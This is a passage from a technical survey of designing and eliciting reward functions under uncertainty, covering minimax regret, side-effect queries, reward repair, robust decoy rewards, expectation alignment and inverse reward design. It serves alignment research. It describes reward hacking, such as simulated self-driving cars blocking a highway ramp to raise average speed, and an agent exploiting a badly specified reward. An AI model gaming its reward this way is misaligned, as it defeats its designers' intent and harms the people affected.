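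Building the list is harder. The πWitness algorithm takes a policy on the list and modifies it to take a different action once in some state, then continue as before. It then searches for a plausible reward under which the modified policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it computes the optimal policy for that reward and adds it to the list. The list is complete when no such reward exists for any modification of any listed policy.

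How long that takes depends mostly on how many independent numbers define the reward. With four such numbers, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. With the number of states fixed at 64, adding reward parameters had a far larger effect:

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies (average) | Time to list them (average) |
|---|---|---|
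| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

This favours rewards with a simple structure. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops questions and algorithms for rewards that are sums of separate terms, such as one for speed and one for breakages. Some of the questions can then be about one term at a time, but Boutilier (2012) notes, for a related family of additive models, that putting the terms on a common scale still takes some questions about complete outcomes. This is again the problem of common units, which the user has to solve here.

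Oh and Kim build the list faster by using the geometry of the plausible set. Each nondominated policy is optimal on one convex region of the set, and together the regions cover it. Their algorithm starts in one region, computes its boundaries from the conditions under which the policy stays optimal, and crosses each boundary into the next region. For the robot, it would start with the short route and cross boundaries at 2/7 and then 8/9. The running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, whereas πWitness slows down as its list gets longer. Oh and Kim report speedups of orders of magnitude, but a reward with many parameters can still have too many regions to visit.

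A partial list of policies may be good enough. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, Regan and Boutilier found that 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Generating them took under two hours, and a designer can do this before the user arrives. Each later computation took less than half a second. Leaving policies off the list can only make the computed regret too low, because the adversary has fewer options. If the best listed policy is within ε of optimal for every plausible reward, the computed minimax regret is too low by at most ε, and the chosen policy's max regret is within 2ε of the minimum.

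πWitness does not supply a value for ε, so in 2011 Regan and Boutilier introduced an algorithm that does. They also update the list during the conversation. As answers shrink the plausible set, some listed policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. Removing them makes room for others that cover the remaining rewards more closely. The system stops asking only when the computed regret plus the error bound is below the user's limit, so the approximation doesn't undermine the guarantee.

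They tested this on a simulated system that guides people with dementia through a task such as handwashing. The system can wait, give prompts that range from mild to intrusive, or call a caregiver. Its reward has 12 parameters, for things such as progress, delay and the penalty for interrupting, and a caregiver would have to supply the values. The list held under 5% of the nondominated policies, few enough to compute minimax regret within a second. With ten seconds to update the list during each answer, the system found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. The guaranteed bound on regret fell to 20% of its starting level after about 12 questions. With a fixed list of the same initial size, this took almost 35 questions, and the bound then stalled at about 18%.

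A user could tolerate answering 12 questions, but a reward with 12 parameters is very small, and someone had already decided which 12 things could matter.

### Asking about side effects

In another common form of the vase problem, the designer has specified the goal well but hasn't said what the robot may disturb on the way. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the environment's features into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those nobody has mentioned. The plausible set then contains every way of sorting the unmentioned features into permitted and forbidden.

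Zhang and colleagues' robot treats every feature the user hasn't mentioned as forbidden to change until the user permits it, even when changing it would be faster. The robot follows the best policy that meets these restrictions. As long as its model of the environment is right and its initial information agrees with what the user wants, it never makes a forbidden change. The restrictions can make the robot inefficient, but it can reduce the inefficiency by asking one question about at most k features.

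Under minimax regret, the robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's maximum regret is the most value the robot could lose by asking it instead of the best other question about the same number of features, across all possibilities for what the user permits. Suppose a robot has a safe route that takes 10 minutes. Crossing a carpet would cut this to 2 minutes, opening a door would cut it to 7, and opening the door and moving a box would cut it to 4. The robot can ask about two features.

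- Asking about the carpet and the door has a max regret of 3. The worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the door and the box are not, so the robot takes 7 minutes when asking about the door and the box would have got it there in 4.
- Asking about the carpet and the box has a max regret of 6, in the same circumstances.
- Asking about the door and the box has a max regret of 8, because the user might allow only the carpet.

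The robot should therefore ask about the carpet and the door.

Many features are not worth asking about. A box in a far corner, for example, is irrelevant if no optimal policy would move it under any combination of permissions. Zhang and colleagues find the relevant features by computing the policies that are optimal under at least one combination. These policies play the same role as nondominated policies. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature doubles the number of combinations to check, although pruning often removes many of them.

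They tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with 10 carpets. The pruned search found questions as good as exhaustive search did, in less time. A greedy heuristic did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, and almost any question did well when it could ask about nearly all of them. The gap between the methods was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. Shortcuts in choosing the question can make the robot less efficient but not less safe, because the robot still changes only what the user has permitted.

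That method must start from a safe route to the goal. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that doesn't know of one. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Keeping the expected number of questions low requires a probability that each feature is permitted, so the worst case no longer guides the choice of questions. Their heuristics came close to the fewest possible questions on small grids.

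### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Polytopes and lists of policies do not scale to rewards with thousands of inputs. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a human-written proxy reward and add a correction learned by a neural network. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, needs a reference policy, which can be mediocre. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, and a person compares that policy's behaviour with the reference policy's. The method then uses these comparisons to update the correction.

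The rule for learning the correction assumes that proxies usually fail by giving bad behaviour too much reward. One penalty keeps the correction near zero for pairs of behaviours that the proxy already ranks correctly. For pairs it ranks wrongly, a second penalty favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one. Both penalties fade over time, so the method can still recover if the assumption is wrong.

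One version has a bound on cumulative regret, the total shortfall over T rounds of learning. It grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth when there are 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the true return is linear in known features of the behaviour and that people choose between two behaviours with a probability given by a standard formula based on the difference in return. The transition probabilities may be unknown if there are finitely many states and actions. This version keeps track of the policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far, much as Regan and Boutilier do, and when necessary it compares the two for which uncertainty is greatest.

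Tracking those policies is intractable in complex environments, so the experiments omit that step and the √T bound does not apply to them. A weaker guarantee does apply under its own assumptions, which include noiseless comparisons and perfect optimisation. If the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. This does not limit how much worse the trained policy can be than the best policy. For example, a delivery robot that never moves could meet the guarantee if its reference policy is also to stay still.

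The experimental results are much better than that floor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four environments in which the proxy is known to fail. In one, a traffic simulation, rewarding average speed leads self-driving cars to block a ramp so that other vehicles can't join the highway. The others involve pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a toy garden. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four. After the first round of feedback, no competing method did significantly better in any environment, and in every environment except traffic the method significantly beat each competitor in at least one round. The results are averages over three training runs per method. A program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with the mistakes people actually make.

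Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments but eventually got worse in the insulin environment, so the repaired insulin reward still favoured some harmful behaviour that policies had not learned in the shorter training.

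## Choosing a reward that is safe for near-optimal agents

However far a designer has narrowed the plausible set, they still have to write one reward, and the agent trained on it determines which policy results. This makes the choice of reward a problem with two levels. At the lower level, the agent returns some policy within the tolerance e of optimal for the reward r̂. At the upper level, the designer picks r̂ from the set 𝒬 of rewards they could write, and prepares for the worst of those policies and the worst plausible objective:

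$$\min_{\hat r \in \mathcal{Q}} W_e(\hat r, \mathcal{R}) \;=\; \min_{\hat r \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \max_{f \in F_e(\hat r)}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathrm{Reg}(f, r)$$

This is a Stackelberg game, with the designer as leader and the agent as follower. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback the same way. In reward hacking, a system scores well by doing something the designer did not want. The paper treats this as a follower exploiting a leader's badly specified commitment.

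Suppose the best and worst returns under every reward in 𝒬 must differ by exactly 1, so that the tolerance e is a share of the range of returns. For the robot near the vase, the designer can then choose a reward that gives the detour 1 and the other two options 0. A robot that can randomise will take the detour with probability at least 1 − e. Its regret is highest if it stays still with the remaining probability e and only speed matters, so the worst-case regret is 2 + 8e. No other reward has a lower worst-case regret when e is below one half. The average of the two objectives, rescaled to the same range, does equally well up to a tolerance of about 0.27. Beyond that it does worse, because it gives the short route a value too close to the detour's.

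Earlier work on reward design assumed a more predictable agent. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), a designer changes a known reward as little as possible so that the agent adopts an approved policy that also does well under the original reward. Wu and colleagues study agents that do not respond exactly as the designer predicts.

### Rewards with a margin for error

The leader is a network's defender, and the follower is an attacker with its own reward for reaching real targets. The defender adds rewards at decoy states, up to a total budget, and earns 1 whenever the attacker reaches a decoy. The standard solution relies on three assumptions, any of which can fail: the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, values the decoys exactly as the defender intended, and optimises perfectly.

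Wu and colleagues deal with all three by choosing decoy rewards away from boundaries. For each attacker policy, the decoy rewards that make it optimal form a convex region. A tiny change at the edge of a region can make a different policy optimal, so they choose rewards far enough inside that changes adding up to less than a margin c leave the policy optimal. In the decoy example, the path through the decoy is worth 2 plus the decoy's reward and the other path is worth 3, so the defender needs a decoy reward of at least 1. A budget of exactly 1 only reaches the edge, but a budget of 1.5 allows a margin of 0.5.

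If an allocation of decoy rewards is optimal for the defender and has a margin, ties between the attacker's optimal policies don't matter to the defender. Suppose the attacker had two optimal policies and one visited decoys less often. Lowering every decoy reward slightly would make that policy strictly better, but this can't happen because the margin keeps the other policy optimal under small changes. Several optimal policies may remain, such as two paths through the same decoy, but they are all equally good for the defender. The defender also loses nothing if the attacker misperceives the decoy rewards, as long as the errors add up to less than the margin c.

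The defender's guarantee against an attacker who optimises imperfectly depends on b, the gap between the attacker's return from its best deterministic policies and from the next best. If the attacker may choose any policy within δ of its optimum, the defender still gets at least a fraction 1 − δ/b of the optimal payoff. Every policy is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones, and each suboptimal policy in the mixture returns at least b less than the optimum. A policy within δ of optimal can therefore give the suboptimal ones a total weight of at most δ/b. Wu and colleagues prove a similar bound for an attacker who randomises, with worse choices exponentially less likely.

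The defender in this model knows its own payoff exactly, so the plausible set in the adequacy criterion has one member. The method is therefore robust to the agent's response but not to uncertainty about the intended objective.

The argument about mixtures does extend to a larger plausible set. Suppose every deterministic policy that is optimal under r̂ has max regret at most d, and no deterministic policy has max regret above D. For any tolerance e up to b,

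$$W_e(\hat r, \mathcal{R}) \le d + \frac{e}{b}\,(D - d)$$

For the reward that gives the detour 1 and everything else 0, d is 2, D is 10 and b is 1, so the bound is exactly 2 + 8e. The bound is loose for the unscaled average of the two objectives, where b is 1.5. At a tolerance of 1, the bound is 7.3, while the actual worst-case regret is about 4.3. Widening the gap b reduces the harm from imperfect optimisation, but it cannot bring the worst-case regret below d.

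### When a robust reward exists, and how to compute it

A defender with a tight budget may have no robust option. Wu and colleagues prove that an optimal allocation with a margin exists exactly when the defender can reach the optimal payoff, with ties broken in its favour, without spending the whole budget. They also prove that if any allocation secures the optimal payoff however the attacker breaks ties, then one with a margin exists.

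Both results depend on the defender's payoff coming from the same states where it can place rewards. Suppose instead that the defender wants the attacker to pass through one square but can only place a reward on another, and two equally good paths lead to the rewarded square. Every positive reward has a margin, yet the attacker may still take the path that misses the square the defender cares about. To rule this out, the margin has to cover changes to every entry of the attacker's reward function, which makes the optimal behaviour unique. The paper leaves open the exact condition for such a reward to exist.

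To compute the most robust allocation, Wu and colleagues reduce the two-level optimisation problem to a single level. A policy is optimal for the attacker when a set of linear conditions holds and, for every state and action, either the attacker never takes the action or the action is as good as any alternative. A 0–1 variable records which, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer programme. The first run finds the defender's optimal payoff. The second finds the largest margin c for which some policy gives the defender that payoff and remains optimal for the attacker when any single decoy reward rises or falls by c. Checking one decoy at a time is enough because the set of decoy rewards for which a policy is optimal is convex.

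They compared this allocation with the standard one in two grid worlds and a graph of possible network attacks. The budget was 4 in each. The worst-case columns show the defender's payoff when the attacker may pick any policy within a millionth of its optimum:

| Test case | Optimal payoff | Standard allocation, worst case | Robust allocation, worst case | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.087 |
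| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.061 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 1.333 |

In the attack graph, the standard allocation places 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other. The robust allocation places 2.667 and 1.333, which uses the whole budget. It places more reward on decoys but achieves the same payoff against a perfect attacker. On the smaller grid, the difference between the two allocations' guarantees grows with the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.001, the standard allocation guarantees 0.107 and the robust one 0.379.

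The robust allocation also did at least as well against attackers who err at random. In the 10 × 10 grid, however, its payoff against the most erratic attacker was about 0.001, while a defender who knew how erratic the attacker was could have earned 0.194. The allocation was also slow to compute, taking 10 to 20 steps per grid and up to six minutes per step on a laptop.

Gan and colleagues have the leader plan for a follower whose response may be up to δ worse than its best. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leader gets at most δ/Δ less than it would against a perfect follower. For any response, the leader has a strategy that makes it better for the follower than every other response by at least Δ, and δ must be smaller than Δ. The leader achieves the bound by mixing its usual strategy with a little of the one that favors the desired response. Even approximating the best robust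 strategy is NP-hard, but simpler substitutes can do much worse. In one game, the leader's usual strategy and its maximin strategy each guarantee at least 0.25 less than the robust one.

Exact solutions matter less when there is a margin. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), the leader also plans for the worst response. The paper notes that the set of possible responses can be very sensitive to the leader's choice. Approximating the leader's best choice may therefore give a quite different result.

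### When the best policy is a mixture

A margin does not help if the designer wants the robot to randomise. The robot achieves its minimax regret of 12/7 only if it takes the short route with probability 1/7, and any reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes always taking the short route optimal. So no single reward function can guarantee the minimax regret when achieving it requires randomising.

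Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, if a randomised policy is optimal, so is every deterministic policy that only takes actions the randomised one sometimes takes. So a reward that makes a randomised policy optimal always lies on a boundary, where it has no margin. Skalse and Abate (2024) likewise show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no reward can make a randomised policy the only optimal one. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where a player may want to choose each move a third of the time.

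A similar problem arises with sets of deterministic policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) discusses an environment with two acceptable policies and two unacceptable ones. Each unacceptable policy combines choices from the two acceptable ones, so any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal.

The robot loses little from this limit, since the detour's max regret of 2 is close to 12/7. The loss can be much larger in other problems. Suppose there are n options and n plausible objectives, and each objective gives 0 to a different option and 1 to all the others. Choosing at random has a max regret of 1/n, but always choosing the same option has a max regret of 1, so the max regret under the best possible reward is n times that of the best policy.

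A reward also cannot rank policies by their max regret. A mixture of two policies can have lower max regret than either policy, but its return under any reward lies between theirs. Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding result for worst-case value. They show that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those objectives. Worst-case value meets this condition only when the same objective gives every policy its lowest return.

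The designer can get around the limit by choosing the reward at random. If the designer rewards the short route with probability 1/7 and the detour otherwise, the expected regret is 12/7 under both objectives. This guarantee holds only on average, because a robot given the reward for the short route still has a regret of 6 if care matters.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar benefit when a principal decides how much freedom to give a biased agent. In one example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent knows, and the agent prefers an action half a unit higher. Regret is the squared distance from the right action. If the principal doesn't randomize, its worst-case regret is at least 1/4. This falls to 3/16 if the principal sets the action to 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The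 best random rule lowers it to about 0.17. Here the principal knows its objective and is uncertain only about the circumstances.

Another way is to train an agent that randomises by design, for example by adding a bonus for unpredictability (an entropy bonus) to its return. If the bonus has weight τ and staying still scores very low, the robot takes the short route one time in seven when the detour's return is about 1.79τ higher than the short route's. The agent is then maximising the written reward plus the bonus, and a designer who misjudges τ gets a different mixture of routes.

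### Judging a reward by the states an agent visits

Calculating regret requires numbers for every plausible objective. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts instead from what a person expects to see. An expectation bounds how often the agent visits certain states, such as never entering a forbidden state or sometimes reaching a goal. A reward is misspecified if any policy that is optimal for the agent violates an expectation. Like the adequacy criterion at zero tolerance, this test covers every optimal policy, but it gives a pass or a fail instead of the size of the loss.

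Mechergui and Sreedharan say rewards go wrong because the person has a mistaken model of the environment or of the agent's abilities. Suppose one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the person confuses the two. Any reward the person thinks correct will make the agent press the wrong switch. They conclude that sometimes no reward is right in both the person's model and the real environment. Their example assumes that rewards attach only to pressing the switches, and a reward for reaching the safe state would work in both.

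Some expectations are also impossible to meet with any reward. If a person expects the robot to take the short route in 10% to 20% of runs, every reward is misspecified, because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy.

The method infers a person's expectations from the reward they wrote. It assumes that every policy that is optimal for that reward in the person's own model meets those expectations. So if some optimal policy visits a state in that model, the state can't be forbidden, and if some optimal policy misses it, the state can't be a required goal. The method runs two linear programmes per state, one to check whether any optimal policy visits it and one to check whether any avoids it. This produces a list of possibly forbidden states and a list of possible goals, both usually longer than the true lists.

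A final linear programme searches the real environment for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possible goal, with a penalty for each failure. If the total penalty is zero, the robot can use the policy. Otherwise, the robot asks the person about the states that caused the penalties, turns confirmed expectations into firm constraints, drops the rest and tries again. As printed, the constraint for a goal only requires its visits plus the penalty to be at least zero, which is always true, so it needs a small positive threshold to work.

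Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world in which the person's model was slightly wrong. The method needed an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, with the highest average in a grid of 121 squares, and its average running times stayed under four minutes. The side-effects method of Zhang, Durfee and Singh, which selects the question with the smallest maximum regret, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes because it had to compute too many candidate policies. A simplified form of inverse reward design, which uses the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, took less than a second but violated between about one and six expectations on average.

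The method's own policies violated none of the person's expectations, but this guarantee holds only if the person answers truthfully and the method has an exact description of their mistaken model. The standard can also be low. A policy that reaches the goal in one run out of a hundred satisfies an expectation of sometimes reaching it, and maximising the written reward is not the final programme's objective. Numerical limits on visits could demand more, but the person would have to supply them.

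## Treating the written reward as evidence: inverse reward design

The reward a designer has already written is also evidence about what they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan use it to infer which states a person expects a robot to visit. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had earlier used it to infer a probability distribution over possible true rewards.

In the example from "Inverse Reward Design", Alice designs a robot that she expects to drive over grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Her reward leaves out lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that takes the reward literally will drive through any lava on its way. But where there is no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. A robot that knows which environment Alice had in mind can therefore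 infer that her reward is no evidence of whether she wants it to avoid lava.

### From a written reward to a distribution

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the environment they are designing for. Let f_r̂ be the visitation frequencies, in that environment, of a robot trained on the written reward r̂. The probability that a designer whose true reward is r writes r̂ is

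$$P(\hat r \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r \cdot f_{\hat r})}{Z(r)}, \qquad Z(r) = \int \exp(\beta\, r \cdot f_{r'})\, dr'$$

The integral covers every reward r′ that the designer could have written. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β they nearly always choose one of the best rewards. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior over true rewards and rescaling gives the posterior, which the robot uses to plan.

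The normalising constant Z(r) keeps the method from favouring rewards that are high for every behaviour. Suppose Alice can write only two rewards, one that keeps the robot on the path and one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the first. With β = 1, if the true reward gives 2 for the path and 0 for the grass, the likelihood of her choice is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If the true reward gives 5 for both, the likelihood is 0.5, since Alice had no reason to prefer either. Without Z(r), the true reward that gives 5 for both would look about 20 times as likely as the one that favours the path.

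The likelihood has a close connection to regret. Dividing the top and bottom by the exponential of β times the best return achievable under r changes nothing, but it turns every return into a negative regret:

$$P(\hat r \mid r) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, \mathrm{Reg}(f_{\hat r}, r))}{\int \exp(-\beta\, \mathrm{Reg}(f_{r'}, r))\, dr'}$$

Ignoring the denominator, an objective is more plausible the less regret the written reward has under that objective in the design environment. The method in effect assumes that the specification was roughly adequate in that environment and keeps the objectives that fit this assumption.

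Z(r) is hard to compute because each r′ requires solving a planning problem. One approximation samples N rewards that the designer might have written and adds the candidate r itself:

$$\hat Z(r) = \exp(\beta\, r \cdot f_r) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, r \cdot f_{r_i})$$

The 2017 paper prints the first term without its exponential. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) restores it. Including the candidate helped in practice. Hadfield-Menell thinks this is because the largest term in a sum of exponentials approximates the whole sum reasonably well, and training on r produces the behaviour that scores highest under r.

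The other approximation integrates over the trajectories the robot could follow instead of over the rewards Alice could have written. This amounts to pretending that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces, and then applying inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.

### Lava at deployment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the deployment maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the problem:

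- In the side-effects version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the design map contained none.
- In the reward-hacking version, two sensors agreed about all the terrain on the design map. At deployment, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- In the raw-observation version, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square, with a different distribution for each terrain. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
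- In the classifier version, the designer trained a classifier on the familiar terrains and attached rewards to its outputs.

The paper shows its results in charts, without exact figures. Robots that combined the inferred distribution with cautious planning did substantially better overall than robots that optimised the written reward. Results with raw observations were similar to the two simpler versions. The classifier version was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

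### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The simplest way to plan with a distribution over rewards is to maximise the expected return. This is equivalent to planning for the average reward, so it does not make the robot cautious. If lava is worth 10 in half of the sampled rewards and −10 in the other half, its average is 0, and the robot treats it as harmless ground. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* therefore uses worst-case value over a set of rewards sampled from the posterior.

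The robot can find the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \min_i \sum_{t} r_i(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\xi}\ \sum_{t} \min_i r_i(s_t)$$

Here ξ is a trajectory that visits the states s_t, and r_i is a sampled reward. Suppose a shortcut crosses one red square and one blue square. Under one sample, red is worth −4 and blue is worth 3. Under another, red is worth 3 and blue is worth −4. The shortcut totals −1 under either sample, so its worst case over the whole trajectory is −1. If the worst case is taken at each step instead, the total is −8, because a different sample supplies the worst case on each square. A robot with a safe alternative worth −2 takes the shortcut under the whole-trajectory rule and the alternative under the step-by-step rule.

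The per-step rule can thus prepare for a combination of rewards that no single sample contains. In the tests, it was still substantially better at avoiding lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because they had only a limited set of samples. If ten unfamiliar terrains are each bad in half of the samples, independently, only about one sample in a thousand makes all ten bad. The per-step rule treats all ten as bad if each is bad in at least one sample, which partly makes up for the missing samples.

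### What to compare the worst case with

Worst-case value depends on where the zero points are, as in the vase example, and the posterior does not determine this. If someone shifts the features so that one of two actions is zero on every feature, the robot picks that action unless the other is better under every sample.

Hadfield-Menell suggests that this would not be a problem with exact inference. That seems doubtful, because the thesis also proves that such a shift leaves the exact posterior unchanged, but the shift can still reverse the choice.

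The remedy is to subtract a reference value c_i from the return under each sampled reward before looking for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three references. The vase example shows how they affect the robot's choice, assuming that the two objectives are the sampled rewards and the robot cannot randomise. Suppose the robot's behaviour in training would return 7 if only speed matters and 0 if care matters.

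| Reference | Reference value: speed, care | Short route, worst case | Detour, worst case | Stay still, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0, 0 | −6 | −1 | 0 | Stay still |
| Behaviour in training | 7, 0 | −6 | −1 | −7 | Detour |
| Log of summed exponentials | 10.13, 0.32 | −6.32 | −2.13 | −10.13 | Detour |
| Best achievable return | 10, 0 | −6 | −2 | −10 | Detour |

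Using the starting state as the reference makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Using its behaviour in training makes it look for something similar at deployment. The training reference worked best in the lava tests, probably because the design and deployment maps were so alike, but it helps less if training went badly. For example, the vase robot would stay still if its training behaviour had returned less than 1 for speed.

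The third reference is the logarithm of the sum, over all trajectories, of the exponential of the return, which is a smoothed version of the best achievable return. With three trajectories it exceeds the best return by at most log 3, about 1.1, but the gap can be larger with many trajectories.

The last row is minimax regret over the samples, which is not one of the three that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried. It needs neither a special state nor a good training run. The robot would solve one ordinary planning problem per sampled reward to find the references, and then a linear programme to choose a policy. The bound would cover only the sampled rewards, which would still need a common scale.

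Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's caution makes it avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Using regret would also help with this problem. Suppose an unknown object could be gold worth 10 or a hazard worth −4. A robot that maximises worst-case value leaves it alone. A robot that minimises worst-case regret without randomising takes it, because leaving gold behind has a regret of 10 and touching a hazard has a regret of only 4.

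### Asking for more rewards

A single written reward mostly shows which behaviour is best in the design environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) learns more by asking the designer to choose from small sets of rewards, including ones that lead to suboptimal behaviour. In the paper's example, Alice's reward for a flight-booking agent omits her dislike of night flights, because the agent never wrongly picked one in training. The method asks her to choose between a reward that selects a $6 night flight and one that selects an $8 day flight. Her choice of the more expensive flight shows the missing preference. In simulations, asking as few as five questions with small sets of rewards led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. The method picks questions for their expected information, whereas Regan and Boutilier pick them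 to reduce regret.

Designers can also write a separate reward for each of several environments. Inverse reward design then multiplies the likelihoods in the posterior. Hadfield-Menell reports two studies of this approach, one with 30 participants and grid maps and one with 60 participants and a simulated robot arm. Participants saw the behaviour they were meant to produce and adjusted sliders until the robot did the same. In both studies, separate rewards took less time and led to lower regret than a single reward for all the environments. They still led to lower regret when the single reward also went through inverse reward design. Participants in the grid study rated the separate approach 5.49 on average for ease of use, against 2.35 for the single reward.

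*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to the designer, multiple environments and cautious planning. The designer sees the same few candidate rewards in every environment of a batch and picks the best one for each. In 12 × 12 grids, the earlier active method needed about 50 questions in one environment to come close to the best performance, and it never fully identified the reward. The batch method found the reward with six questions in five environments each (30 answers), three questions in five environments each (15 answers), or one question in ten environments (10 answers). When each batch introduced new features, it needed about 40 answers to reach the best performance.

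While the robot was very uncertain about the reward, cautious planning cut the variance of its return across the plausible rewards almost in half, but it also made the robot take safe routes with much lower returns. In the extreme case, which Liampas calls "blindness to success", a robot ignores its goal and stays in states it considers safe. This loss of return disappeared once the robot was almost sure of the reward. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the answers, so the experiments show little about how well people could answer.

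The best of the four planning rules that Liampas tried subtracts the variance of the sampled rewards from their average. This rule also depends on where each objective's zero point is set. If the two vase objectives are equally likely, average return minus variance is −62 for the short route, −16.75 for the detour and 0 for staying still. Adding 16 to every "care matters" return changes these scores to 10, −0.75 and −56. The robot now takes the short route instead of staying still, because the short route's return is 10 under both objectives.

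### Between the average and the worst case

Planning for the average ignores uncertainty, while planning for the worst sample can let one very unlikely reward decide everything. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average with a measure of the bad tail:

$$\max_{f \in F}\ \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(f, r)] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(f, r)]$$

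Here ψ measures how well policy f does under reward r, and it can be the return. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst 5% of the posterior when α = 0.95. The user sets λ between 0 (only the tail counts) and 1 (only the average over the whole posterior counts).

Suppose the vase robot believes there is a 5% chance that care matters, and it cannot randomise. With α = 0.95 and ψ equal to the return, it stays still if λ is below about 0.12, takes the detour if λ is between about 0.12 and 0.75, and takes the short route if λ is higher. If ψ is instead the negative of regret, the robot takes the detour if λ is below about 0.71 and the short route if λ is higher. It never stays still, because staying still has a 95% chance of losing 10 points of speed, and that loss now counts as part of the bad tail.

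The regret-style variant that Brown and colleagues test subtracts the demonstrator's return under each reward instead of the best achievable return. A policy that copies a poor demonstrator therefore scores zero even when its regret is large. The same method could subtract the best achievable return, because that is also a fixed number for each sampled reward.

With a finite set of samples, the whole problem is a linear programme. A grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, given a distribution over rewards, which could come from inverse reward design. Two small examples show the effect of the settings:

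- A factory can replace ageing machine parts or do nothing, which is cheaper on average but occasionally very costly. With λ = 1 it never replaces them. With λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the two middle stages of ageing and always does in the last. Intermediate settings gave up a little average return for a much better tail.
- A robot sees one demonstration that avoids red squares, but not what to do in a corner where red lies on the shortest way out. With λ = 0, the return-based version takes a shortcut through one red square, because white squares may be costly too. The demonstrator-based version avoids red completely.

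If the posterior is right, the policy's return is at least its CVaR with probability at least α. This is weaker than a bound over the whole plausible set. With α = 0.95, an objective whose probability is 0.1% gets at most 2% of the weight in the tail average, however bad the policy is under it. Comparing rewards also requires common units, so in the demonstration example Brown and colleagues scale every sampled weight vector to length 1. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the objective to continuous states and actions and unknown transition probabilities.

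### When the assumptions about the designer fail

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the design environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this is false in the four environments they use to test reward repair. In their traffic simulation, inverse reward design would count the blocked ramp as evidence that the designer wanted the ramp blocked. They also say that a prior can be hard for people to provide, and their own method doesn't need one.

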